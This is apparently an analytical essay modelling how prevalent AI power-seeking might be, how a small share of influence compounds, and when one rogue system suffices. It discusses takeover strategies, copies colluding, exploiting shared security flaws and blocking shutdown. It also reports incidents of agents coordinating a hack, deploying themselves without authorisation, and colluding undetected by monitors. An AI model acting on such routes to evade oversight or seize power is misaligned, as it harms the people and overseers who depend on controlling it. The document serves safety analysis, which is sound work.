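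Shulman suggests building AIs whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and credibly promising to narrow the gap between what potentially threatening systems get by cooperating and what they could get by force. If these measures raised the systems' satisfaction to an even spread from 0.5 to 1, the share seeking power at a 50% chance of success would fall from half to zero. At a 99% chance, 98% would still seek it. The measures would therefore help most with systems that have a moderate chance of success.

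Thorstad's doubts apply even when takeover is easy. He notes that an AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but not dangerously so. An AI would be willing to disempower humanity only if it gave far too little weight to that harm or valued something else so highly that the harm seemed worth it, and he doubts that training will produce either kind of AI. Having many routes to power may let an AI avoid methods it objects to, but that doesn't help if it objects to the result. I think this is the best reason to doubt that the share of systems seeking power would approach 100%, even among those with a decisive strategic advantage.

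Tarsney allows that an agent might be averse to power-seeking in itself and avoid it even when it would maximise expected utility, so we could never be certain that an agent would choose more power. But he adds that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, we should think it as likely to be attracted to power-seeking as averse to it.

Those two possibilities don't always cancel out. Suppose half of the systems in the simple model subtract 0.3 from the value of an attempt and the other half add 0.3. At a 50% chance of success, 20% of the first group and 80% of the second seek power, so the overall fraction is still 50%. At a 1% chance, these adjustments raise the overall fraction from 1% to 15.5%, because the first group's fraction can't fall below zero, while the second group's rises to 31%. At a 90% chance, they lower the overall fraction from 90% to 80%.

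Developers try to train their systems not to seek power, so aversion to power might be more common than attraction to it. But Carlsmith mentions that an AI might come to value power for its own sake if power had often helped it earn rewards in training.

### What tests of weak systems can miss

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 systems that each have a 1% chance of gaining power, and finds that 10 of them seek it. If satisfaction is evenly spread among the systems and nothing else holds them back, 900 of them would seek power if they had a 90% chance. This could happen without any mistake by the auditor or deception by the 890 additional systems that would now seek power.

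More tests of the same kind may not help. In a second hypothetical population, 5% of systems have satisfaction spread evenly from 0 to 0.05, and the other 95% would refuse power even if success were certain. At any chance of success up to 5%, the same fraction of both populations would seek power. At a 90% chance, 90% of the first population would seek it, compared with 5% of the second. To tell the two populations apart, the auditor would have to offer the systems a chance above 5% and they would have to believe it was real.

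Counting failed attempts can be just as misleading. With a 10% chance of success, 100 of 1,000 systems in the simple model would try, and 90 would fail. With a 90% chance, 900 would try and 90 would again fail, but the number of successes would rise from 10 to 810. Carlsmith notes that people have room to learn from a failed takeover attempt that was unlikely to succeed. That opportunity shrinks as success becomes more likely.

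Tests can also overstate the problem. A test that makes seizing power look easy may reveal a willingness that the system would never act on when its real chance of success is 1%. A reported prevalence is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor also reports how likely the systems thought they were to succeed, what they would have had to do, and what would have happened to them if they had failed.

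## How a small share of influence can grow

A power-seeking system that is too weak to take over today may prefer to wait and build up its resources. If its influence grows even slightly faster than everyone else's for long enough, its share can go from a tiny fraction of the total to most of it.

### The compounding rule

Suppose power-seeking systems hold 1 of every 100 units of resources, and everyone else's resources grow at a continuous rate of g per year. The growth advantage, d, is how much faster the power-seeking systems' resources grow, so theirs grow at g + d. After T years, they have e^((g + d)T) units and the others have 99e^(gT). When we divide the first by the second, g cancels. If s₀ is the share at the start and s is the share after T years, then

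s / (1 − s) = e^(dT) × s₀ / (1 − s₀)

So the odds of the influence share grow by a factor of e^(dT), whether the economy is expanding or shrinking. If prevalence stays the same, the influence ratio grows by the same factor.

The power-seeking systems hold half of the resources when the odds reach 1. Starting from a share of x, this takes

T = ln((1 − x)/x) / d

A group that starts with 1% of all resources takes about 46 years to reach half if d is 0.1, and 4.6 years if d is 1. Going from half to 99% takes the same time again. The size of the starting share has a fairly small effect on these times. With d at 0.1, a group that starts with a millionth of all resources needs 138 years to reach half, which is three times as long as the group that starts with 1%, or 10,000 times as much.

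If the advantage varies from year to year, we add up the yearly figures. An advantage of 0.5 for four years adds up to 2, and so does an advantage of 0.1 for 20 years. Either multiplies the odds by about 7.4, which raises a share of 1% to only about 7%. After the advantage ends, the share stays there unless the others start to grow faster.

A group's average growth advantage can be misleading when its members differ. Suppose ten power-seeking systems hold one unit of influence each and everyone else holds 990. One of the ten has a growth advantage of 1 and the other nine have none, so the average is 0.1. The group reaches half of all influence after about 7 years, rather than the 46 years calculated from the average, and by then the fast-growing system holds 981 of the group's 990 units.

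Assadi (2023), in *Will humanity choose its future?*, gives a historical example of uneven growth. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world GDP from about 1% to about 15%, which multiplied the ratio of its GDP to the rest of the world's by about 17. Over 150 years, that would take a growth advantage of only about 2 percentage points a year. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% today to, say, 95%. This seems a little generous. Multiplying the ratio by 17 again would take the country to about 75%. To reach 95%, its growth advantage, added up over the years, would have to be about 1.6 times Britain's.

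### Which investors end up with the wealth

Economists have studied a version of this process for decades. Some argued that markets would gradually move wealth to the people who make the best decisions, until everyone else stopped mattering. This is the market selection hypothesis, and it holds only under certain conditions.

*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) gives the example of an economy in which one of two events, A or B, happens in each period. Traders can buy one security that pays out if A happens and another that pays out if B happens. Each trader consumes a fixed fraction of her wealth and divides the rest between the two securities according to how likely she thinks each event is.

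Suppose A has a 60% chance. One trader knows this, another thinks the chance is 50%, and both save the same fraction of their wealth. The ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, whenever A happens and by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, whenever B happens. The logarithm of the ratio therefore rises by an average of 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8, or about 0.02, per period. This is the compounding rule with a d of 0.02, plus random variation. If the accurate trader starts with 1% of the wealth, she will typically need about 230 periods to reach half.

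Saving matters as much as accuracy. If the accurate trader saves 95% of her wealth each period and the less accurate trader saves 98%, his higher saving rate adds ln(0.98/0.95), or about 0.031 per period, to the growth rate of his wealth relative to hers. That is more than the 0.02 he loses through his mistaken beliefs, so he ends up with nearly all the wealth.

The general theorems differ mainly in what they assume about saving:

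- In 1992, as Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, recount, they showed that a trader whose investment rule gives her wealth share the highest expected growth rate eventually owns everything. If all traders save at the same rate, this means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. If nobody does that, the most accurate trader may not win.
- Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save. He showed that if they are all equally patient, those who make accurate predictions prosper most and drive out those who don't.
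- Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, allowed patience to differ as well. They proved that in any outcome where nobody could gain without somebody else losing, only patience and beliefs determine who survives. Taste for risk makes no difference.

The third result covers economies that have complete markets, in which traders can bet on every event that matters to them, and a total amount of goods that stays within fixed limits.

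When markets are incomplete, the trader with accurate beliefs can lose. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two equally patient traders can save only by buying a single asset. The asset doubles their money each period, but one trader wrongly believes it will triple the money. His optimism leads him to save more, and his wealth relative to the accurate trader's grows by a factor of 1.5 every period. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate trader has less than 2% of their combined wealth after ten periods. She would like to bet against the optimist's forecast, but no available security lets her.

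The result can also fail in an economy that grows quickly without limit. Blume and Easley show that the winner may then be a trader whose desire for more consumption fades more slowly as she gets richer, even if she is less patient or less accurate than her rivals. If AI made growth much faster, systems with easily satisfied goals might therefore lose ground to systems that always want more.

In these theorems, traders gain share by saving more or having more accurate beliefs, so a power-seeking AI would have a growth advantage only if it did one of these. It might save more. Suppose all AI systems earn the same return, but the owners of ordinary systems withdraw 5% of their resources each year while a power-seeking system reinvests everything. Its growth advantage is then about 0.05, and its share takes roughly 90 years to grow from 1% to half. The theorems also assume that everyone follows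 the rules of the market. An AI could grow faster than this by stealing, or more slowly if its owners can take everything it holds.

### Why chasing the highest expected gain can lose

A plan that maximises expected wealth may do badly in the long run. Suppose a gambler starts with 1 unit and can repeatedly make an even-money bet that she wins 60% of the time, so each round she either gains an amount equal to her stake or loses the stake. The table shows her wealth after 100 rounds if she always stakes the same fraction of what she has. The typical result is the median, which comes from 60 wins and 40 losses.

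| Stake in each round | Average result | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 51 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 2,200 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 83 million | 0 |

Staking everything gives by far the highest average, but she keeps any money only if she wins all 100 bets, which has a chance of about 6.5 in 10²³. The average is high because she would have 2¹⁰⁰ units in that one case.

A stake of 20% gives the best typical result under the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected growth rate of wealth. For an even-money bet, the fraction of wealth to stake is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. The typical growth rate is about 0.02 per round, the same as the accurate trader's advantage in the market example.

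Firms face a similar problem. According to Blume and Easley, the economists Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed that a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends will almost surely go bankrupt at some point. Such a firm pays its owners everything above a fixed reserve, and a long enough run of losses will eventually exhaust it.

For the same reason, a power-seeking system's expected share of influence can differ greatly from its typical share. Suppose a system starts with 1% of all resources and bets everything it has each round, while everyone else's resources stay the same. After five rounds, there is about an 8% chance that it has won every time and holds 24% of the total. Otherwise it has nothing. Its expected share has risen to 1.9%, but its typical share is zero. After ten rounds, its expected wealth is higher still, but its expected share has fallen to about 0.55%, because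 a share can't exceed 100% however much the system wins.

A large group of reckless systems might do better than any one of them. DeLong, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann argued that overconfident investors could gain wealth as a group even though nearly all of them would lose, because the wealth of a lucky few would grow so fast. Blume and Easley reply that this holds only with infinitely many investors. In a finite group, even the lucky ones eventually lose their gains, and the group's share of wealth goes to zero.

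A system that keeps staking everything it has will almost certainly go broke eventually, but that may take a while. Suppose a million systems start with equal stakes, and in each round every remaining system makes a separate bet with a 60% chance of doubling its stake and a 40% chance of losing it all. After ten rounds, about 6,000 are still solvent, and together they have about six times as much as the whole million started with. The expected number of survivors doesn't fall to one until round 27, when a survivor would have 134 million times its original stake. It could then stop gambling, or use its winnings for a single decisive act. However, a million copies of the same model might all make the same bet, in which case they would all go broke together.

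### Hanson's argument for long views

In *Long Views Are Coming*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that competition will eventually favour whoever can plan for the distant future. Animals evolved brains that could plan a few moves of a chase. Farmers reliably saved grain for the winter and for spring sowing only after a lot of cultural selection. Organisations today can manage modest plans over a few years but usually fail at anything much longer. Hanson expects that, if competition continues, some competitors will come to care about the distant future, plan well for it, and then dominate.

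This resembles Christiano's claim that selection favours patience, but Hanson puts more weight on the ability to plan. He thinks a major obstacle to long-term planning is that planners have little reason to get it right. A failed five-year plan can ruin a planner's career, but a planner can earn a good living from a fifty-year plan that fails after they retire. He suggests using prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, to reward those who forecast well.

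In a second post, *Long Views Are Competitive*, he adds that people with long-term aims have to pay more attention to their rivals. A firm with slightly higher costs than its competitors will probably survive the year but is less likely to survive for decades. Under the compounding rule, a disadvantage of 0.02 lowers a firm's odds by only 2% in a year but by 63% in 50 years.

Hanson's conclusion depends on how large the advantage of planning is. If taking a long view made planners' resources grow by 1% a year relative to everyone else's, long-term planners would need about 460 years to go from 1% of resources to half. The world might change too much in that time for the same way of planning to keep its advantage. Assadi notes that technology has recently changed too fast for the practices best suited to one level of technology to take over before the next level arrived. He thinks selection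 could become stronger again if technology stopped changing.

The market theorems partly support Hanson, because patience helps a trader survive. But in the one-asset example, the optimist won by saving more for a mistaken reason, so a growing share of wealth doesn't prove good long-term planning. And as Crawford suggests, people who take the distant future seriously may also be too cautious to gain much influence.

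One of Hanson's readers pointed out that losing a competition doesn't always harm the loser much. States with weak institutions can survive for decades because the powers on the UN Security Council enforce a norm against conquest. Another reader argued that if fierce competition leads to the same outcome whatever we do, we should concentrate on futures with weak competition, where our choices could make a difference. That is a reason to plan for weak competition, but it doesn't make weak competition more likely.

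Hanson also considers freeing some organisations from tight human control and letting selection favour those with better long-term views. He admits that he hesitates to create powerful entities whose preferences differ from those of the people alive at the time. Such organisations wouldn't count as power-seeking if their makers meant them to have that freedom.

### How people might end the competition

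Hanson thinks that most people who claim to take long views wrongly assume that somebody will be able to control competition. Assadi is less sure than Hanson that nobody will be able to control it. He defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He gives the example of early farmers, who were less well fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers. Farming supported more people on the same land, so the farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over it.

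He describes three things that could prevent an evolutionary future:

- A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but have bad long-term effects. It might come about by agreement or by conquest.
- States or other groups could coordinate without a government over them. The fishers of Alanya in Turkey stopped overfishing by limiting licences, drawing lots for numbered spots and moving along one spot each day, and they enforced the system themselves. Countries also cooperated to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.
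- Defence could become much easier than attack, so that groups could ignore their rivals without being overrun. Before ships could reach them, some hunter-gatherers on remote islands were protected from farming societies in this way.

The first two could reduce the growth advantage, for example through a ban on the methods that produce it. Strong defence would let others keep what they already had, but it wouldn't stop a power-seeking group's share from growing. A group whose share fell from 99% to 50% because its rival had expanded into empty territory might be no worse off.

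New technology could make agreements easier to reach and enforce. Assadi mentions reliable lie detectors and robots that rivals build together to enforce a treaty. As a reason for caution, he cites a 2015 programming contest in which entrants had to write nuclear weapons inspection software that looked sound but contained a hidden flaw. The winning program could be made to accept an object with very little fissile material as a genuine warhead, so a country could have used it to pretend to disarm.

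Assadi uses the three conditions to calculate a minimum probability for an evolutionary future, assuming nothing else could prevent one. He doesn't defend particular figures. If we thought there was a 70% chance of no world government, a 70% chance of no strong coordination given that, and a 70% chance of no strong defensive advantage given both, the minimum would be about 34%, provided humanity doesn't first go extinct or lose control to AI. We could dismiss an evolutionary future only if we were very confident that at least one of the three conditions will hold.

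Ending competition has its own dangers. Assadi warns that a world government could become a tyranny with no outside rivals to expose its failures. The timing would also matter. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) includes how distributions of power become locked in among the possible ways of influencing the long-term future. If power-seeking systems started with 1% of resources and had a growth advantage of 0.1, a settlement that froze everyone's share after 20 years would leave them with 7%, but one after 46 years would leave them with half. Assadi notes that AI systems which don't age and can restore their original goals might keep a society's values unchanged indefinitely. Power-seeking systems with these abilities could preserve their own position in the same way.

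### What stops compounding

A system's share of influence can also stop compounding without a world government or a treaty, because a growth advantage often depends on an opportunity of limited size. A system that earns unusually high returns in a market worth 3% of the economy can't use that market to reach 50% of the economy. Its advantage shrinks as the market fills up, and it needs a new opportunity to keep growing.

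The system's operators may also catch it and confiscate what it has. Suppose a single system has 1% of all resources and runs a 10% risk of this each year, again at a continuous rate. If its growth advantage is 0.1, it has only about a 1% chance of reaching half of all resources before somebody catches it. If its advantage is 1, it has a 63% chance, because it is exposed to the risk for less than five years. For a large group of systems that face this risk separately, we can subtract the risk from the growth advantage. With a growth advantage of 0.1 and a yearly risk of 0.1, the group gains nothing on average.

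Redistribution can hold a share down without anyone identifying the power-seeking systems. Suppose operators take back a fraction τ of all systems' resources each year and divide it equally among the systems. If p is the prevalence, the power-seeking systems' share levels off when their gain from faster growth equals their loss from redistribution:

d × s(1 − s) = τ × (s − p)

If 1% of systems have power-seeking goals and their growth advantage is 0.1, their share of influence levels off at about 51% when operators redistribute 5% of influence a year, 10% when they redistribute 10%, and 2% when they redistribute 20%. A modest change in the redistribution rate can therefore greatly change the final share.

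Rivals can also copy whatever gives a system its advantage. If an advantage starts at 0.5 and imitation reduces it by about 22% a year, the total advantage over all future years is 2, so a share of 1% never exceeds about 7%. This requires rivals to learn quickly. Blume and Easley suggest that in a small, slow market such as housing in Ithaca, New York, people may learn from one another faster than they trade, but that in well-developed financial markets, wealth may change hands much faster than knowledge spreads.

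How much influence power-seeking systems gain also depends on what their rivals copy. If the rivals adopt only a power-seeking system's methods, its share stops growing. But if companies train new models to imitate everything the system does, some of those models may also pick up its goals. The combined share of power-seeking systems could then keep rising even though the original system's share does not.

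## When one power-seeking system is enough

A power-seeking system with very little influence could still cause a disaster if the disaster takes only one act. Suppose each of 1,000 AI systems runs a laboratory in which it could make and release a deadly virus. If one of them does so, the disaster happens even if the other 999 are trustworthy, so the outcome depends on the most dangerous system rather than the average one.

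### The chance of at least one

If the prevalence is p, a randomly chosen system has a chance of 1 − p of not being power-seeking. Suppose there are n systems and they are independent, meaning that one system's goals tell us nothing about another's. We can then multiply these chances, so the probability that none of the systems is power-seeking is (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one is power-seeking is

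1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each system independently has a 0.1% chance of being power-seeking, the chance that at least one is power-seeking is about 10% with 100 systems, 63% with 1,000, and over 99.99% with 10,000.

But a power-seeking system might not succeed. If each one makes a single attempt with a 1% chance of success, a randomly chosen system has only a 0.001% chance of both being power-seeking and succeeding. Replacing p with that figure in the formula gives about a 1% chance that any of the 1,000 systems succeeds. If each power-seeking system could make 100 independent attempts, that chance would rise to about 47%.

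### When the systems are copies

Now suppose that all 1,000 systems are copies of one model, and that training had a 0.1% chance of giving this model power-seeking goals. Then there is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 are power-seeking, and otherwise none is. The expected number of power-seeking systems is still one, but the chance of having at least one falls from 63% to 0.1%.

So if a single power-seeking system is sure to cause a disaster, the independent systems are over 600 times as dangerous as the copies. The comparison changes if several power-seeking systems have to act together to cause one. The table gives the chance that there are enough of them.

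| Number needed | 1,000 independent systems | 1,000 copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 26% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.36% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 0.06% | 0.1% |
| 10 | About 1 in 9 million | 0.1% |

Most real cases lie in between. With ten independently trained models and 100 copies of each, there is about a 1% chance that at least one model is power-seeking, but if one is, so are all 100 of its copies. Separately trained models may also share causes of failure, such as a common training method. If we think the prevalence is equally likely to be 0% or 0.2%, the average is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one power-seeking system among 1,000 separately trained ones is 43% instead of 63%.

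Copies that want the same thing have an obvious reason to cooperate, though they may have less reason if each wants something for itself, such as to keep running. Suppose a lone system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, but 1,000 copies working together have a 50% chance. The overall chance of a disaster is then about 0.01% with independent systems and 0.05% with copies, so the copies are more dangerous. If a lone system had a 1% chance of success, the independent systems would be more dangerous however well the copies cooperated, because the copies' overall chance can't exceed 0.1%, the chance that they seek power at all. In general, when these chances are small, n copies are more dangerous than n independent systems if the copies' joint chance of success is more than n times a lone system's chance.

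Copies also share weaknesses. If they all try the same method, one defence may stop them all, and catching one may expose the rest. Even copies with the same goals may behave differently, because they have different tasks and information. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI coordinated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face over several days through an unsanctioned message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents communicated on the board, and *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a Spanish-language account of the investigation, reports that 700 joined the attack. The agents were apparently not all copies of one model, but the case shows that supposedly isolated agents can cooperate on a large scale even when some don't take part.

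### Why most aliens staying at home isn't enough

In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, Hart (1975) applied similar reasoning to aliens. People had suggested many reasons why no extraterrestrials live on Earth, such as that advanced civilisations prefer spiritual contemplation to travel or destroy themselves in nuclear wars. Hart objected that any such reason would have to apply to "every race in the Galaxy, and at every time".

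Hart pointed out that a reason for civilisations to stay at home would be insufficient to explain why none have reached Earth, even if it worked 90% of the time. For example, a love of contemplation might explain why the inhabitants of a planet near the star Vega stayed at home in 600,000 BC. But their descendants might have had other interests a thousand years later, and civilisations near other stars might never have shared that love. He concluded that ours is probably the first civilisation in the Galaxy.

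He discussed the possibility of 10,000 alien civilisations but didn't calculate a probability. If each independently had a 99% chance of staying at home, the chance that all of them would stay is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. For an even chance that nobody leaves, each would need about a 99.993% chance of staying.

In Hart's argument, one expanding civilisation is enough because its colonies can found more colonies. Travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, settlers could cross most of the Galaxy in about 650,000 years, or roughly twice that if they paused between voyages. Both times are short compared with the Galaxy's age of about 10 billion years. Similarly, if an AI can copy itself onto other computers, each copy can make more copies.

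Hart's point about time may apply to AI too, because a system's goals can change. If each of 1,000 systems had an independent 0.01% chance per year of acquiring power-seeking goals, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did so within ten years.

However, Hart's argument assumes that nobody stops the first colonists. He mentions the idea that an advanced civilisation is keeping Earth as a wildlife preserve, but rejects it partly because nobody has suggested a way to test it. If such a civilisation existed and could keep others out, one group of would-be colonists would no longer be enough.

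The argument also fails if a single obstacle affects everyone. If travel between stars were impossible, no civilisation could reach us, whatever it wanted. Hart therefore argues that such travel is feasible, and calculates that a nuclear-powered ship would need to carry only about nine times its own weight in fuel. For AI, good security in every data centre might stop all power-seeking systems without anyone having to identify them. But if every data centre used the same security software, one flaw could let any power-seeking system out.

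### The unilateralist's curse

One actor can also be enough when everybody means well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg imagine 20 countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and goes ahead. In a real case they cite, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century, and one grazier, Thomas Austin, released a dozen or two in 1859. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

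In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each agent estimates the value of an action and takes it if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1 and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each agent then has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the action worthwhile. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50% with four agents and 97% with 20.

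When the members of a large group each estimate the value of an action, and their errors are as likely to be too low as too high, the average estimate will be close to the truth. But if any member can act without the others' agreement, whether the action happens depends on the highest estimate, which tends to get further from the truth as the group grows. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse, and it is worse when nobody can undo the action.

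Agents can reduce the problem by holding a majority vote or by requiring stronger evidence before acting alone. In a version of the model where the average value of an action is zero, each member of a group of four should act only if it estimates the action's value to be above 1.

An AI might seek power because it wrongly believes that this would be best for everyone, so estimates of how common power-seeking is should include systems with good intentions and bad judgement. The more systems there are that can act alone, the more likely it is that at least one will act on such a mistake, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Copies with the same information will probably make the same mistakes. This weakens the curse, because 1,000 copies provide little more than one independent judgement, but it also makes a majority vote among them almost useless.

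Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their advice to conform, because dissidents and whistleblowers have often done good by acting alone. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues the same point. This is a reasonable objection to making everyone always defer to the group, but adding more people who can act alone still makes it more likely that somebody will, whether the action is good or bad.

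### The apocalyptic residual

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if anybody could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Such people are rare, but if enough people could make the bomb, some would want to use it.

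Bostrom defines the devastation of civilisation as an event at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or cutting global GDP by more than half for over a decade. One bomber might destroy a city, but it would take hundreds of them to cause destruction on that scale. He contrasts this with a biological weapon that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that could kill billions after a single release, so one group would be enough.

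The number of actors able to cause a harm matters as much as how rare the motive is. Bostrom says that if only one in a million actors would choose to launch a nuclear first strike, it wouldn't be so alarming for a handful of them to have the ability. But if 10 million had it, the chance that at least one would choose to strike is over 99.99%. He also discusses harms that need a great many contributors, such as global warming, which wouldn't be a problem if only a small fraction of the people who could drive cars or cut down trees did so.

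*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the skills and equipment to create new pathogens. It argues that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of such people, and that AI assistants could greatly increase that number. The chance is roughly proportional while it is small. Doubling the number of people would raise a 1% risk to about 2%, but it would raise a 63% risk to only 86%.

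An extreme motive can also exist for years without leading to a catastrophe. The cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to end the world and sought nuclear and biological weapons. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. In 2023, somebody turned OpenAI's GPT-4 into an agent called ChaosGPT and instructed it to destroy humanity. It researched nuclear weapons and posted tweets, but Hendrycks and colleagues note that it couldn't make workable long-term plans or hack computers.

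### When one isn't enough

An actor who needs other people's help can fail if one of them refuses. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a Soviet submarine that came under attack from American depth charges in October 1962. The captain and the political officer agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo, which would have been enough on any other Soviet submarine in the area. But Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the flotilla, happened to be aboard, and he persuaded the captain to wait for orders from Moscow. An AI that needs people to build its machines or approve its purchases could face similar refusals, though it might deceive those people or replace them with other AI systems.

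Defenders can also stop a power-seeking system before it does much harm. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with unintended goals would not necessarily be a problem if people were powerful enough to prevent its harmful actions. In the earlier example, 1,000 independent systems had a 47% chance of at least one success when each power-seeking system could make 100 attempts. If defenders learned enough from the first failure to block every later attempt, only the first attempt could succeed, and the chance would fall to about 0.6%.

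Defenders need time as well as resources. The omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the US population and half of Europe's within 100 days of its detection. If a power-seeking system released a virus that spread as fast, defenders who controlled 99% of the world's money and computing power might still respond too late. They would have a better chance against a system that needed several years to build factories.

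One system is also less dangerous if the damage it can do is proportional to its resources. Suppose 1,000 systems each control $1 million and the worst any of them can do is steal it. One power-seeking system could then steal at most 0.1% of the total. In such cases the influence share is the right quantity to estimate, and the chance that at least one system is power-seeking matters much less.

### Whether AIs can check one another

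There is a strong argument that one advanced AI would be enough if it could copy itself widely or release something that spreads by itself. It would need only one gap in the defences, while defenders would have to protect every laboratory and data centre. Companies may also run many systems for many years, which would give rare goals and unlikely accidents more chances to matter. If the AI had a decisive strategic advantage, other systems couldn't stop it even if they had good goals and noticed what it was doing.

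However, an advanced AI would probably face other AIs, which Carlsmith expects to be improving security and watching for trouble. Together they might have far more resources than it did, and it would have to hide its preparations from them. According to SuanNi's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, a 2026 report by METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that agents could secretly start limited unauthorised deployments, but that these didn't survive a thorough investigation. This is encouraging, but future systems may be better at hiding, and somebody has to decide to investigate.

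Researchers have begun to work out how AIs could check one another. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, give an example with three lakes and six factories. Each factory must dump one load of pollutant into one of two lakes, and four loads kill the fish in a lake. One AI agent decides for the first three factories and another for the last three. If either agent puts one of its three loads into each lake, the other can add at most two loads to any lake, so no lake receives more than three. Fish die only if neither agent does this.

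Mohsen and Naumov say that a decision process has k-oversight if, whenever harm occurs, at least k agents each had at some point a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. The lake example has two-oversight, which protects against one rogue agent. More generally, (k + 1)-oversight protects against k colluding rogue agents. Mohsen and Naumov prove that whenever k-oversight is possible, k agents are enough to provide it, and they give an efficient method for finding a suitable arrangement.

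Some decisions can't be arranged this way. If there are only three factories and two loads are enough to kill the fish in a lake, no way of dividing the decisions between agents provides two-oversight. The proof shows only that other agents could prevent the harm, and they might not want to or might make a mistake. It also assumes that each agent can make only the decisions assigned to it, so it doesn't cover an agent that hacks into a factory another agent controls.

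Another approach is to use separate AIs as overseers. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes overseers that have no stake in the task the other agents are rewarded for. The overseers would look for suspicious patterns in the agents' behaviour and for hidden signals in their messages and stored memories, and could then slow the agents down or ask a person to investigate.

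*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers prompted AI agents to collude, either explicitly or by implication, and told some of them that their thoughts would be monitored. When the prompt only implied that an agent should collude, this warning led to significantly more collusion. Yet small AI models that judged the agents' written reasoning rated it no more collusive than without the warning. More capable judges might have noticed a difference, but an overseer that relied on similar judgements would have missed the increase in collusion.

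Using different models to check one another would make shared failures less likely, but it would also add more models that might be power-seeking. Suppose a company requires two AIs to approve every payment, and each has a 0.1% chance of being power-seeking. If they are copies of one model, there is a 0.1% chance that both are power-seeking and could steal the money together. If they are different models and their chances are independent, the chance that both are power-seeking falls to one in a million, but the chance that at least one is rises to about 0.2%.

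If a company requires two AIs to approve every payment, a single power-seeking AI couldn't steal money alone, but it could block every payment. Bostrom and colleagues treat this kind of blocking as another form of the unilateralist's curse, and give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. For payments, it seems worth accepting a higher risk of obstruction to make theft much less likely. Requiring both AIs to agree before the company could switch either of them off would be a bad idea, because the power-seeking AI could block its own shutdown.

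## What has been measured in people and in AI agents

Most of the evidence about the influence ratio comes from studies of people. Psychologists have studied whether ruthless people are more likely to become leaders, and economists have studied whether dishonest students want government jobs. Both groups asked whether people with a troubling trait tend to end up in influential positions, though neither was trying to measure power-seeking. The evidence about AI agents is newer and consists mostly of counts of misconduct.

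### Psychopathic traits and leadership

According to one headline, 1 in 5 CEOs is a psychopath. If 1 in 100 people were psychopaths, that would make them 20 times as common among CEOs as in the general population. Headlines like this led researchers at Iowa State University and the University of Alabama to look at the evidence (Iowa State University, 2018).

*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 92 independent samples. It examined whether people with psychopathic tendencies are more likely to become leaders, whether they are effective leaders, and whether they practise "transformational" leadership, which roughly means inspiring their followers. *When Do Effect Sizes Actually Capture Effects?* (Amari, 2023) lists the pooled correlations.

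| Outcome | Samples | People | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming a leader | 46 | 32,680 | 0.07 | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Effectiveness as a leader | 42 | 6,838 | −0.04 | −0.09 to 0.00 |
| Transformational leadership | 13 | 1,220 | −0.18 | −0.35 to −0.01 |

People with psychopathic tendencies are slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly worse at leading. The correlation with becoming a leader seems to vary between settings. Amari gives a range of −0.04 to 0.19 for the middle 80% of settings, so in some of them such people may be slightly less likely than others to become leaders.

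These studies measured milder psychopathic tendencies rather than counting psychopaths in the clinical sense. Iowa State University describes these tendencies as boldness, meanness (a lack of empathy) and disinhibition (impulsiveness). Landay and colleagues also found that men with more of these tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders, but that there was almost no such link among women.

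### What a correlation of 0.07 amounts to

We can convert the correlation into something closer to an influence ratio if we assume that the trait and influence are jointly normal. Among 10,000 people, 100 are in the top 1% for the trait and 100 are in the top 1% for influence. If the trait and influence were unrelated, we would expect one person to be in both groups. With a correlation of 0.07, we would expect 1.6.

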